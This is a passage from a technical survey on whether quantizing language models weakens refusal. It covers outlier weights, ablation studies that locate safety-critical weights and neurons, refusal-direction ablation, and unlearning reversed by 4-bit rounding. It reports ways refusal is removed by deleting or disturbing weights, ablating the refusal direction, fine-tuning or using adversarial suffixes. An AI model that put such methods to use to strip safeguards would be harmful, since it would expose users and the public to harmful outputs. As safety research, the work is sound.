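coverage = observed overlap / number of safety-critical weights

Suppose a model has 7 billion weights. A method protects 1% of them (70 million), and 3% (210 million) are safety-critical. By chance, the two sets would share 2.1 million weights. If researchers find an overlap of 21 million, the enrichment is tenfold, which is strong evidence that the method disproportionately protects safety-critical weights. But the coverage is only 10%, so the method still rounds the other 189 million safety-critical weights.

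Coverage equals enrichment times the protected share of the model, so a small protected set can't cover much, however enriched it is. The table uses the same model and varies the protected share from SqueezeLLM's, the smallest, to the upper end of WINDQuant's range.

| Protected share | Overlap by chance | Coverage at tenfold enrichment | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 0.9 million | 4.5% | 15% |
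| 1% | 2.1 million | 10% | 33% |
| 3% | 6.3 million | 30% | 100% |

Coverage, the share of the safety-critical set that the method protects, is a better guide to whether a quantized model will still refuse than enrichment, which shows only whether the two sets are related. But coverage is still a rough guide, because it counts every safety-critical weight equally, and a tenth of them might account for most of the refusal behavior.

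Statistical significance is almost no help here, because the sets are so large. Two random sets of these sizes would overlap by 2.1 million weights on average, with a standard deviation of only about 1,400. An enrichment of 1.01 would therefore be about 15 standard deviations above chance, yet too small to matter in practice.

It is safer to calculate the overlap expected by chance separately for each matrix than for the whole model. If both sets lay in the same half of the model's matrices but were otherwise unrelated, the whole-model calculation would give an enrichment of 2. The selection rules may still differ within each matrix, since Wei and colleagues take the same share of every row, while SpQR's sensitive weights cluster in certain columns and attention heads.

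Some researchers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the overlap by the number of weights in at least one of the sets. For two unrelated sets that each contain 5% of the model's weights, the expected overlap is 0.25% of the model and the union is 9.75%, so the index is about 0.026. Even an index as small as 0.05 is therefore nearly twice the chance level. The index can't reach 1 when the sets differ in size, and for sets of 1% and 3% its maximum is a third.

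### The case for dependence

The argument for dependence is that a few weights strongly affect everything the model writes, and that refusal is low-dimensional, meaning that a small number of directions inside the model account for most of it. Refusal may therefore depend on those few weights.

There is good evidence that super weights have a large effect on a model, but not that large weights in general do. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down-projections, with almost no effect. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at 12.21, although its largest weights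 (about 1.20) are larger than OLMo-1B's (0.83). Those five models may still have super weights that a search by size missed.

Another result from Wei and colleagues is also evidence that refusal is low-dimensional. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column vector and a row vector, and its rank is the smallest number of patterns needed. Wei and colleagues looked for patterns that matter for refusals and are orthogonal to those that matter for ordinary answers. These patterns made up about 2.5% of the ranks, which is a small share but would be about 100 patterns in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

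The inference from these premises is weak because a low-dimensional behaviour isn't necessarily sparse. A rank-one change generally alters every weight in its matrix, so a behaviour can have one dimension and still be spread over 16 million weights.

Subramanian and colleagues make this precise by assuming that a fine-tuned behaviour occupies a few random directions in the space of all N weights. Each weight then carries on average 1/N of the behaviour, and any k weights carry k/N. In OLMo-1B, 8,192 weights would carry about six millionths of the behaviour. A protected set of 1% of the weights would carry 1%, an enrichment of exactly 1. This result depends heavily on the assumption of random directions, and outliers are far from random features of a network. The calculation therefore gives a baseline for measurements but doesn't refute dependence.

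The training experiments by Subramanian and colleagues are more informative. Before any fine-tuning, OLMo-1B answered 60.65% of four-choice science questions correctly. Training only the 4,096 highest-ranked super-weight candidates reduced this to 26.30%, about what guessing would give. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64.18%, though they ran this control only once. LoRA, a common method that trains a low-rank addition to each chosen matrix, reached 66.88%. When they retrained with the 1,000 largest changes in the LoRA update frozen, accuracy was about 62.8% over three runs, the same as without freezing.

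A model can evidently learn a new skill without changing its outliers, and the learned change need not have critical points of its own. The skill here was answering science questions, so the result applies to refusal only by analogy. Refusal could also still depend on the outliers in one way. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adjusts the signals that reach the super weights, which act as fixed amplifiers. Refusal might need those amplifiers, but so would everything else the model does, so the dependence would not be specific to refusal.

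### Outliers precede safety training

Models have outliers before they learn to refuse, which is an objection to a special link between the two. Yu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kovaleva and colleagues, which found that weight outliers emerge gradually, starting early in pretraining. They also examined two instruction-tuned models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and found their super weights at the same coordinates as in the pretrained versions. Llama-2-7B-chat had gone through Meta's full safety training, which neither created a new super weight nor moved the old one.

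This finding is about positions, though, and a weight can keep its position while its value changes. Subramanian and colleagues report that super weights changed by only 0.03% on average during LoRA training. This doesn't supply the missing evidence about values, because their LoRA edited only the attention matrices. The super weights are in the MLP, so they couldn't have changed much.

The outlier weights grew large in pretraining and persist through safety training, which is evidence that they are not specific to refusal. It is much weaker evidence that refusal can work without them, because safety training could use an existing outlier without changing it, just as it uses the grammar the model has already learned.

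### The small-update hypothesis

Quantization might instead weaken refusal for a reason that doesn't involve outliers. Safety training may make only small changes to a model's weights. If a change is much smaller than the distance between adjacent grid levels, rounding may give the weight the same value it would have had without the training.

The best-known evidence comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular texts. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the models' weights to 4 bits. With unlearning methods that were also designed to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before quantization, and 83% after it. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

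In one case, a model that had unlearned the news articles scored 0.3 for reproducing them word for word. Its 4-bit version scored 33.2, close to the 34.2 scored by a 4-bit version of the model that had never unlearned anything. Quantizing the unlearned model with AWQ instead gave 29.4, and GPTQ gave 30.1. AWQ scales up salient channels, so if the unlearning had depended mainly on those channels, you might have expected AWQ to preserve it better.

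Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by bins, the ranges of values that round to the same level. If a weight's old and new values share a bin, they are identical after quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation and puts the width of a 4-bit bin at about 16 times that of an 8-bit one. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) found that the weights of an unlearned 7-billion-weight model had moved by 0.00003 on average, while their 4-bit bins were 0.268 wide. More than 99.9% of the weights stayed in the same bin.

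### Do small changes vanish?

That figure looks decisive, but it isn't. Suppose that training shifts every weight upwards by 0.2 of a step, and that the weights sit at random positions within their bins. A weight crosses into the next bin only if it started in the top fifth of its own. So 80% of the weights stay where they were, and 20% move by a full step. The average shift is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 steps

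which is the same as before rounding.

Rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 steps per weight, twice the size of the shift. But the noise partly cancels when many weights act together. In a row of 4,096 weights that all push an output in the same direction, the total shift is 819 steps, with a standard deviation of about 26.

Mishra and Mehreen's changes were much smaller, averaging about 1/9,000 of a quantization step. You would expect one weight in 9,000 to cross a rounding boundary, so an overlap above 99.9% is compatible with the average change surviving in full. The change would probably disappear in a row of 4,096 weights, but across a matrix of 16.8 million, about 1,860 weights would cross, give or take 43. Their step was also very coarse, because they set it from the range of a whole matrix or the whole model instead of a small group of weights.

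For the same reason, the measure in *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) can mislead. It counts a change as surviving quantization only if the change is at least half a step. In the example above, it would count no change as surviving, even though a fifth of the weights changed level.

Quantization undid the unlearning in large part because of the training code, according to *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026). Zhang and colleagues' code stored the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values lie further apart as they get larger. A typical training step changed a weight by about 0.00001. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding erased the change at every step and the weight never moved. Weights near 0.001 could move because the gaps there are only about 0.000008.

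As a result, this kind of training left 83% to 95% of the weights unchanged. Nearly all the changes occurred in weights smaller than about 0.004, and those weights couldn't grow past that size. A coarse 4-bit grid rounds many of them to zero or to the levels next to it. The assumption of random positions then fails, because few or none of these weights are close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it.

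Yuan and Yuan tested this by changing only how the computer stored each update. They used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is right on average. They stopped training early so that they could compare models that had forgotten similar amounts. Quantization to a 4-bit floating-point format raised verbatim recall by 24.9 points in the ordinary models and by 2.1 points in those with stochastic rounding. The models with stochastic rounding also had larger updates on average, which accounts for some of the difference.

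In another experiment, they trained a 1-billion-weight model at 32 bits, so that no updates got lost, but allowed only about 9% of the weights to change. When only the weights nearest zero could change, 4-bit rounding brought back 26.2 points of the forgotten material. It brought back none when the changes were limited to random weights or to the largest weights. In this setting, the changes most at risk from rounding were in the smallest weights, which a method that protects the largest weights would leave unprotected.

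Outliers can survive fine-tuning unchanged simply because the number format is too coarse to record the updates. In one of Yuan and Yuan's runs on Llama-2-7B, every weight of at least 0.008 kept exactly its original value.

Rounding can also erase small changes to weights that already lie on a grid. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, on dialogues in a distinctive style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. Rounding the fine-tuned weights to an 8-bit floating-point format cut the style score to 1.081, while the general score rose slightly from 1.438 to 1.491. Choosing the scale to minimize squared rounding error lowered the style score further, to as little as 0.260.

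They attribute this to the small size of the fine-tuning changes. A further reason may be that DeepSeek released the original weights in an 8-bit format, which the researchers converted to 16 bits before fine-tuning. If the new grid matched the old one, most weights started at the centre of a bin, and any change of less than half a step would disappear. A standard objective can't detect this loss, because the original model cancels out of the error:

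(W_quantized − W_original) − (W_tuned − W_original) = W_quantized − W_tuned

When they chose scales that preserved the direction of the changes instead, the style score recovered to as much as 1.761.

None of this is about refusal, but Yuan and Yuan also ran a small test in which they trained a Qwen2.5 model on template refusals, and they report that the refusals were lost in the same way after 4-bit rounding. This supports the idea that rounding can remove refusal, though template refusals are much simpler than the behaviour that Meta or OpenAI train. Whether it happens in a released chat model depends on how large the safety updates are, what format they were stored in and how fine the quantization grid is.

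### Telling the explanations apart

If rounding erases small changes, a quantized chat model should drift back towards its pretrained version. It should become less safe, but no less safe than the pretrained model, and keep its general ability. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores needed for a rough check. On SafetyBench, which measures accuracy on safety questions rather than refusal, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3 before fine-tuning and 62.6 after it.

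With 4-bit weights and activations, simple rounding reduced the score to 37.5, well below the pretrained model's. Perplexity rose from 7.23 to 118.39, so this was general damage rather than a return to earlier behaviour. OSTQuant, which rescales and rotates the values before rounding, scored 57.5, between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. That score would fit a partial return to pretrained behaviour, but at least some of the damage must have been general, because average accuracy on 11 other tasks also fell from 68.03 to 65.32, below the pretrained model's 67.24.

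Protecting outliers doesn't separate the explanations either, because it gives the other weights a finer grid, which should also help small changes survive. A better test would hold the grid fixed and vary which weights keep their 16-bit values. Researchers could compare protecting the outliers, an equal number of random weights, and the weights that safety training changed most.

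## Where ablation studies locate safety-critical weights

Testing whether refusal depends on outlier weights requires a list of safety-critical weights. Researchers usually find these by ablation, which means damaging part of a model and measuring what it can no longer do. They score the weights on text in which the model refuses a harmful request, then delete or disturb the highest-scoring weights and count how often the model still refuses.

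Later studies have followed the approach Wei and colleagues took in 2024, and still use their scores as a baseline. Their evidence is old by the standards of the field and comes from two versions of Llama-2-chat, with 7 and 13 billion weights. They chose these models because few others with public weights had gone through such extensive safety training, and they warn that models with different training might behave differently.

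### Scoring weights on refusals

Wei and colleagues took their safety data from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions. They used Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals to 420 of them and kept the other 100 for testing. For general ability, or utility, they used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, after filtering out anything related to safety. They computed each score on a sample of 128 prompts with their responses.

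Both scores come from pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights. The Wanda score is the salient score, |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖, with activations taken only from the response tokens. It therefore reflects the model's activity while generating a refusal and could miss weights that matter only while the model processes the request.

The SNIP score multiplies each weight by a gradient:

average of |W_ij × ∂L/∂W_ij|

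The loss L is high when the model assigns the given response a low probability. The product estimates how much L would change if you set the weight to zero. Because of the absolute value, a high score can mean that deleting the weight makes the refusal either less or more likely.

For a single token, SNIP and Wanda rank the weights within a row in the same order because, as with the Fisher score, each weight's gradient is its channel's activation times a factor shared by the whole row. Over a longer text their rankings differ, mainly because SNIP gives more weight to tokens where the row's output affects the loss more. Wei and colleagues selected the same share of weights from every row, so only the ranking within rows affected which weights they chose.

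### What the model lost

Wei and colleagues measured attack success by phrase matching on the 100 test instructions, and utility by average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-chat. To get a "safety-specific" set, they subtract the parts that matter most for utility.

| Removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.58 |
| Weights with the top safety scores | about 1 | about 0.35 |
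| Safety-specific weights, 2.10% of the total | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Safety-specific weights, 2.41% of the total | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Safety-specific directions | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Removing the top-scoring weights ended refusal, whichever score Wei and colleagues used, but it also destroyed nearly all the model's other abilities. Three of the six tests have two possible answers and the other three have four, so guessing would average about 0.375. A model that scores 0.35 has no measurable ability left. As they suggest, a model that can no longer write grammatical text can't write a refusal either.

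The set difference gave a much more selective result. Removing under 3% of the weights brought attack success close to 1, while accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Wei and colleagues call this loss of utility mild, which slightly understates it, because the model lost about a third of its accuracy above chance. Refusal clearly suffered more than general ability, so the set is partly specific to safety by the definition used here.

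The last row of the table shows the effect of removing the low-rank patterns, or directions, described earlier. Refusals fell by nearly the same amount as when 2.10% of the individual weights were removed, but accuracy barely changed, whereas removing the individual weights lowered it by five points. This suggests that safety and general ability are better separated by directions that span many weights than by individual weights. If so, any list of safety-critical weights is an approximation, and so is any overlap between that list and a protected set.

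Removing fewer weights weakened refusal without ending it. The 13-billion-weight model had originally resisted every adversarial suffix in the test, a suffix being a string of text that an attacker optimizes to make a model comply. After less than 1% of its weights were removed, the model still refused most plain requests, but attacks with suffixes succeeded 82% to 92% of the time. A test that only counts refusals of plain requests could therefore miss damage in a quantized model too.

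Wei and colleagues also tried to locate safety by probing. For each attention head, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless instructions using that head's activations. In the smaller model, the classifiers for about half of the 1,024 heads were more than 95% accurate, and the worst was 78% accurate. Yet removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers was less selective than removing the weights identified by the set difference. Much of the network carries information about harm, but this isn't evidence that refusal depends on every part that does.

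### How much safety and utility share

Subtracting the utility set from the safety set removes the weights they have in common, but the size of that overlap can be calculated from the percentage of weights that remain. When Wei and colleagues subtracted the top 5% of weights by utility score from the top 5% by safety score, 2.41% of the weights remained, so the other 2.59% must have been in both sets. The table repeats this calculation for four pairs of sets in Llama-2-7B-chat, all with SNIP scores.

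| Top safety set | Top utility set | In both | Expected by chance | Enrichment | Share of safety set in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.37% | 0.01% | 37 | 37% |
| 3% | 7% | 2.14% | 0.21% | 10 | 71% |
| 5% | 5% | 2.59% | 0.25% | 10 | 52% |
| 8% | 9% | 5.01% | 0.72% | 7 | 63% |

These overlaps are far above chance. The Jaccard index for the two 5% sets averages about 0.35, compared with 0.026 for unrelated sets. Wei and colleagues calculated the index for each matrix and found it lower in the MLP than in attention. They found the same pattern when they compared directions instead of weights. Safety and utility are therefore easier to tell apart in the MLP, though they share many weights there as well.

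Some of this overlap comes from how the scores are calculated. Both sets of scores use the same weight sizes, so large weights tend to score higher in both. Outlier channels also tend to have large activations whatever the text, which raises the scores of the weights in their columns. Two unrelated skills, such as arithmetic and translation, would probably overlap well above chance for the same reasons. Wei and colleagues did not compare safety with a third skill, so an enrichment of 37 is not evidence that refusal is more closely tied to generally important weights than other skills are.

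For quantization, the size of the overlap matters more than its cause. A method that protected the top 1% of weights in each row by SNIP score on ordinary instructions would also protect 37% of the top 1% of safety weights, without using any safety data. But the safety weights it protected would be those that also matter for ordinary instructions. It would round all the safety-specific weights, because they are by definition outside the top 1% for ordinary instructions.

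This is the best argument from ablation that ordinary protection could preserve a model's general ability but still let its refusals degrade. The argument has a gap, because no real quantization method protects exactly the utility set. Wei and colleagues also used only SNIP for the set difference, since it had worked slightly better than Wanda in early trials. A method that protects weights by the salient score might therefore protect some of the safety-specific ones.

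Deletion is also much harsher than rounding, so a safety-specific weight outside the protected set may come through quantization almost unchanged.

### Safety neurons

Other researchers look for safety-critical units larger than single weights. Wei and colleagues call a single weight a neuron, while others use the word for a whole row or column of a matrix. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) points out that the field has no consensus on what a "safety region" is or how finely to divide the model when looking for one.

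Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied MLP neurons, each a single intermediate activation that feeds one column of the down-projection. They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B first on ordinary conversations and then, with DPO, on harmless answers. They then ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed between the two stages.

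The ranking was tested by running both versions of a model side by side and, at each token, copying the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the safer version into the other. Copying these neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total depending on the model, recovered over 90% of the safety improvement. In Llama-2-7B, the harmfulness score (lower is safer) fell from −2.4 to −12.0, about the same as the safer version's −11.8, and perplexity stayed at 5.4. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect.

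Copying activations is a different test from removing weights. It shows that these neurons are enough to produce safer answers, but not that the model needs them, because the model might have other ways of refusing that the experiment did not test.

Chen and colleagues also compared safety with other skills, which the earlier study did not do. They repeated the DPO stage with other training data and ranked the neurons again each time. In Llama-2-7B, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were closely correlated, while those for reasoning and for extracting information from text were much less similar to either. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness, whereas two random sets of 20,000 neurons would share only about 1,100.

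These shared neurons activated differently in the two cases. Copying their activations from a model trained for helpfulness into one trained for safety made the second model's answers more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. So the same neurons, with the same weights, can support either behaviour. When Chen and colleagues looked at which tokens the top safety neurons promote, they found food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, but none related to safety.

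Chen and colleagues made models safer with a training method that multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned factor and leaves the original weights unchanged. The models presumably used neurons that had developed during pretraining, which makes it harder to think of safety as a set of dedicated weights. However, developers usually train all the weights, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how that would affect safety neurons.

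Two later studies removed neurons instead of copying them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, found that less than 1% of neurons are consistently crucial for handling harmful requests. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified neurons that respond to harmful requests in each of several languages, then subtracted those also active on normal text. Switching off the remaining neurons raised the average attack success rate against Qwen3-8B by 25.85%, while switching off random neurons made a negligible difference. The subtraction has the same drawback as the set difference, because it excludes any neuron that safety shares with general ability.

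### Disturbing weights instead of deleting them

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, changed both the score and the kind of damage. Their score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), is

|σ × ∂S/∂W_ij|

Here S is the average probability, estimated by a judge model, that the tested model's answers to harmful requests are safe. The factor σ is a standard deviation computed from the tested model's weights that represents how far a weight is likely to move. Choosing a token is a discrete step that blocks gradients, so Qi and colleagues replace each token with a smooth blend of possible tokens. Gradients can then pass from the judge's output back to individual weights.

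SNIP and Wanda multiply by the weight's own size when scoring it, but ESI does not. In quantization terms, Wanda finds salient weights, while ESI finds sensitive ones, measuring sensitivity by the effect on safety instead of the usual loss.

Qi and colleagues damaged the chosen weights by adding random noise. Noise is closer to rounding than deletion is, though rounding errors have a fixed upper limit and depend on the grid. They computed all the weight scores on AdvBench prompts. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, after they added noise to 1% of the weights. The last two models in the table are mixtures of experts.

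| Model | Undisturbed | Random | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3% | 15.6% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2% | 16.9% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 13.0% | 13.4% | 18.1% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 19.5% | 20.1% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 20.1% | 21.2% | 43.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |

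The random column is good evidence that the top-ESI weights affect safety disproportionately, and the Llama-2 study lacked this control for its small removals. Noise in a random 1% of the weights raised attack success by about a point at most, while noise in the top 1% by ESI raised it by 21 to 47 points. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counted as a success. Gibberish would not qualify, so these models must still have been able to write coherent answers.

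The Wanda column is the most relevant to outliers. Disturbing the weights that are most salient on harmful prompts raised attack success by 4 to 24 points, so refusal depends more on salient weights than on random ones. But disturbing the weights ESI chose did more damage in every model. The weights that matter most to refusal evidently include some that aren't salient, so a method that protected only salient weights would probably leave many of the important ones exposed, even if it calibrated on harmful requests.

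There are two reasons for caution. Wanda and SNIP estimate the effect of deleting a weight, so a test with noise may understate how well they find safety-critical weights. Qi and colleagues also did not report general ability after adding the noise. The disturbed models could write coherent answers, but the noise might have damaged other abilities as well as refusal.

In the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, which had no separate stage of safety training, adding noise to the top 1% of weights by ESI raised attack success from 55.1% to 78.5%, while adding it to the top 1% by Wanda had almost no effect (55.4%). ESI must therefore pick up something besides the refusal that such training produces. It may find weights that affect how the model responds to harmful requests in general, including weights that make it more willing to answer.

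### Training and freezing the same weights

If a small set of weights strongly influences safety, training only those weights should be an efficient way to make a model safer. Qi and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on refusals for 100 steps. Updating only the top 1% of weights by ESI cut the model's attack success rate from 41.2% to 5.2%, compared with 4.0% when they updated all the weights and 32.7% when they updated a random 1%.

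Freezing the weights most important to safety does not keep a model safe during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmless instructions, a procedure known to weaken refusal. Attack success rose to 94%, and it rose just as far when they froze the 48% of weights with the highest safety scores. Freezing 67% lowered it only to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

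Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to classify news articles, updating only the 10% of weights with the lowest ESI scores. Attack success rose from 15.0% to 15.8%, whereas it rose to 25.4% when they updated a random 10%. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the method freezes 90% of the model, far more than Wei and colleagues tried.

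A quantized model could keep every safety-critical weight exact and still refuse less often because its other weights changed. Rounding is less likely than fine-tuning to cause this, since rounding errors don't follow a gradient towards compliance. Finding out how much rounding the unprotected weights weakens refusal requires measurements on quantized models.

### Which layers and matrices

Studies have located safety-critical weights in different places. Qi and colleagues found them mainly in the middle layers of dense models (where every token passes through all the weights), especially in the attention value matrices and the MLP. In mixture-of-experts models, they found such weights mostly in the MLPs of late layers.

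The concentration of safety-critical weights in value matrices is more striking than the one in the MLP because it is hard to explain by size. The value matrix holds only about 2% of a layer's matrix weights in Llama-3-8B, while the MLP holds so many that most of any random selection would fall there.

A mixture-of-experts model chooses among alternative MLPs, called experts, and where the safety-critical ones appear to be may depend on how researchers combine their scores. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) looked for them in the 16 layers of one such model, OLMoE. When it selected the top experts separately for each batch of prompts, between 86% and 96% of them were in the first four layers. When it averaged the scores over batches before selecting, the experts were spread almost evenly through the network. The early experts reacted strongly but differently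 to different prompts, and averaging cancelled out much of that reaction. Neither result matches the late layers that Qi and colleagues identified, although they studied other models.

Results for neurons also vary between models. Chen and colleagues found safety neurons mostly in the deeper layers of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but in the first and last layers of Gemma-7B.

Another candidate is the down-projection, the matrix in which super weights occur. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) reports that safety-critical weights in Llama-2-7B-chat are concentrated there, but leaves comparisons with random weights and with the largest weights to future work. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) gives a reason to expect this matrix to play some role. An MLP neuron processes each token separately, so it can only strengthen or transform a safety signal that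 is already present. It does this through its column of the down-projection, which adds to the token's vector. The paper therefore defines safety neurons as those whose contribution points along the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests in activation space and drives refusal.

These maps don't match the maps of protected weights very well. SpQR's stripes of sensitive weights in attention were missing from the value projection, where Qi and colleagues found a concentration of safety-critical weights, and SpQR's sensitive weights were more concentrated in deeper layers than in middle ones. The down-projection looks like a better match, but the two sets could easily both lie in that matrix without sharing any weights, because it has 45 million weights per layer in Llama-2-7B and a super weight is just one of them. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Qi and colleagues compared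 their safety-critical weights with the set a quantization method protects, so the overlap that would settle the question is still unmeasured in their models.

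## Whether the refusal signal travels in outlier channels

LLM.int8() and AWQ both give extra protection to the weight columns that read from channels with large activations. If the refusal signal travels through these outlier channels, both methods would protect the weights that read it, though neither was designed to. If it travels through ordinary channels, a method could preserve every outlier and still damage refusal.

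### The refusal direction

Researchers usually look for the refusal signal by comparing averages. They run harmful and harmless requests through a model, record the activation vector at one layer and one token, and subtract the averages:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The resulting vector has one entry for each channel. It varies by layer and token position, so researchers compute one for every layer at several token positions at the end of the prompt. They keep the one that does best in two tests.

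The ablation test checks whether the model needs the direction in order to refuse. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, researchers remove the part of every activation vector x that points along it, at all layers and tokens:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

If refusal depends on this direction, the model starts to answer harmful requests when the direction is removed. The addition test checks whether the direction is enough to cause refusal. Researchers add the direction, r, to the activations at its own layer while the model processes harmless requests, and count how many it now refuses. Arditi and colleagues published this procedure in 2024 and found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models of several designs.

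A channel with large activations may contribute little to this direction. Suppose a model has three channels, with average activations of (60, 2, −1) on harmful requests and (60, −1, 3) on harmless ones. The difference is (0, 3, −4), and r̂ is (0, 0.6, −0.8). The first channel is the largest, but it drops out because it has the same value in both cases. Massive activations are similar, since they hardly change with the input. The outlier channels that LLM.int8() protects may vary more, so whether they carry refusal has to be measured.

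### The direction after quantization and pruning

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They quantized both models with LLM.int8() and AWQ, and also pruned them by deleting half of the weights, chosen by size or by Wanda score. They computed each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and used another 32 of each to choose the best one.

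Every compressed model still had a single direction that passed both tests. In the quantized models, the best direction came from the same layer and token as before quantization (layer 14 and the last token in Llama-2, layer 12 and the fifth token from the end in Llama-3). In four of the five pruned models, it came from a different layer, a different token, or both.

Chhabra and Khalili also measured the cosine similarity between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was between 0.990 and 0.996 in the quantized models. In the pruned models, it ranged from 0.337 to 0.539 for Llama-2 and from 0.732 to 0.902 for Llama-3.

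Both quantization methods protect outlier channels, so this result is consistent with the idea that refusal travels in those channels. But the models pruned by Wanda score also kept their most salient weights, and their refusal direction still changed, which suggests that the direction depends partly on weights that aren't salient.

The size of that change is uncertain, though, because when the best direction moves to another token, the cosine similarity compares vectors from different places, which might also differ in the original model. The only pruned model whose direction stayed in place had the highest similarity, 0.902.

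The comparison between quantization and pruning is also uneven. Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for every method. For a 16-bit model, that means 8 bits per weight, which is a much milder change than deleting half the weights. Developers normally use AWQ at 3 or 4 bits. The experiment had no quantized model without outlier protection, so it can't show that the protection preserved the direction.

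Bhandari and Wade provide some evidence that the refusal signal doesn't travel in outlier channels. They extracted directions for sentiment and for length of reasoning from four models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They dropped refusal from their plans, so their results bear on it only by analogy. With 8-bit weights, the directions had a cosine similarity to the originals of between 0.989 and 0.998. With NF4, a 4-bit format that doesn't treat outlier channels specially, the similarity was between 0.945 and 0.990. Directions for behaviour can evidently survive fairly coarse rounding without special treatment of those channels.

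Quantization can change a model's behaviour even when it preserves the steering directions. In the same experiments, NF4 quantization reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering, although its steering directions hardly changed.

Pruned models whose refusal direction shifted more were not consistently less safe, although Chhabra and Khalili attribute the models' lower safety to that shift. In one pruned version of Llama-2, the direction's similarity to the original was only 0.351, yet the model complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16% before pruning. Adversarial suffixes succeeded 13% of the time against a pruned Llama-3 with a similarity of 0.902, but 4% of the time against one with a similarity of 0.732. The rate before pruning was 1%. A repair they tried is better evidence that the direction matters. When they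 strengthened the original direction in the matrices that write to the token's vector at one layer, attack success fell in 16 of 20 comparisons, by up to 41% of its previous value.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, measured danger recognition rather than the refusal direction. They checked which words about danger or illegality a model's activations favour just before it answers. Their score is the probability that the activations favour more of these words for a random dangerous prompt than for a random safe one. At 8 bits, this score changed by at most 0.011 in six models of up to 9 billion weights. At 4 bits, it fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, but the share of harmful answers did not rise.

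One of the six was a Qwen3-4B model whose refusal direction someone had removed. Rounding it to 4 bits raised its recognition score from 0.593 to about 0.679. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that quantization partly erased the edit, much as it can undo unlearning. The model still gave harmful answers to 87.5% of the dangerous prompts, down from 90.4%.

None of these experiments shows which channels carry refusal, because a direction can stay the same whether it lies in a few outlier channels or is spread across thousands of ordinary ones.

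### Inferring location from the choice of scale

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of overlap, quantizing the key-value cache of eleven chat models but not the weights. The cached key and value vectors also have channels, and values in a few of these channels vary over a much larger range than in the rest.

One test is to round the same activations twice, once with a single scale shared by all channels and once with a separate scale for each, and compare how many refusals are lost. Separate scales make the rounding steps finer for channels with a narrow range of values, but not for the channel with the widest range. So if separate scales restore refusal, the refusal signal was probably in the narrow channels.

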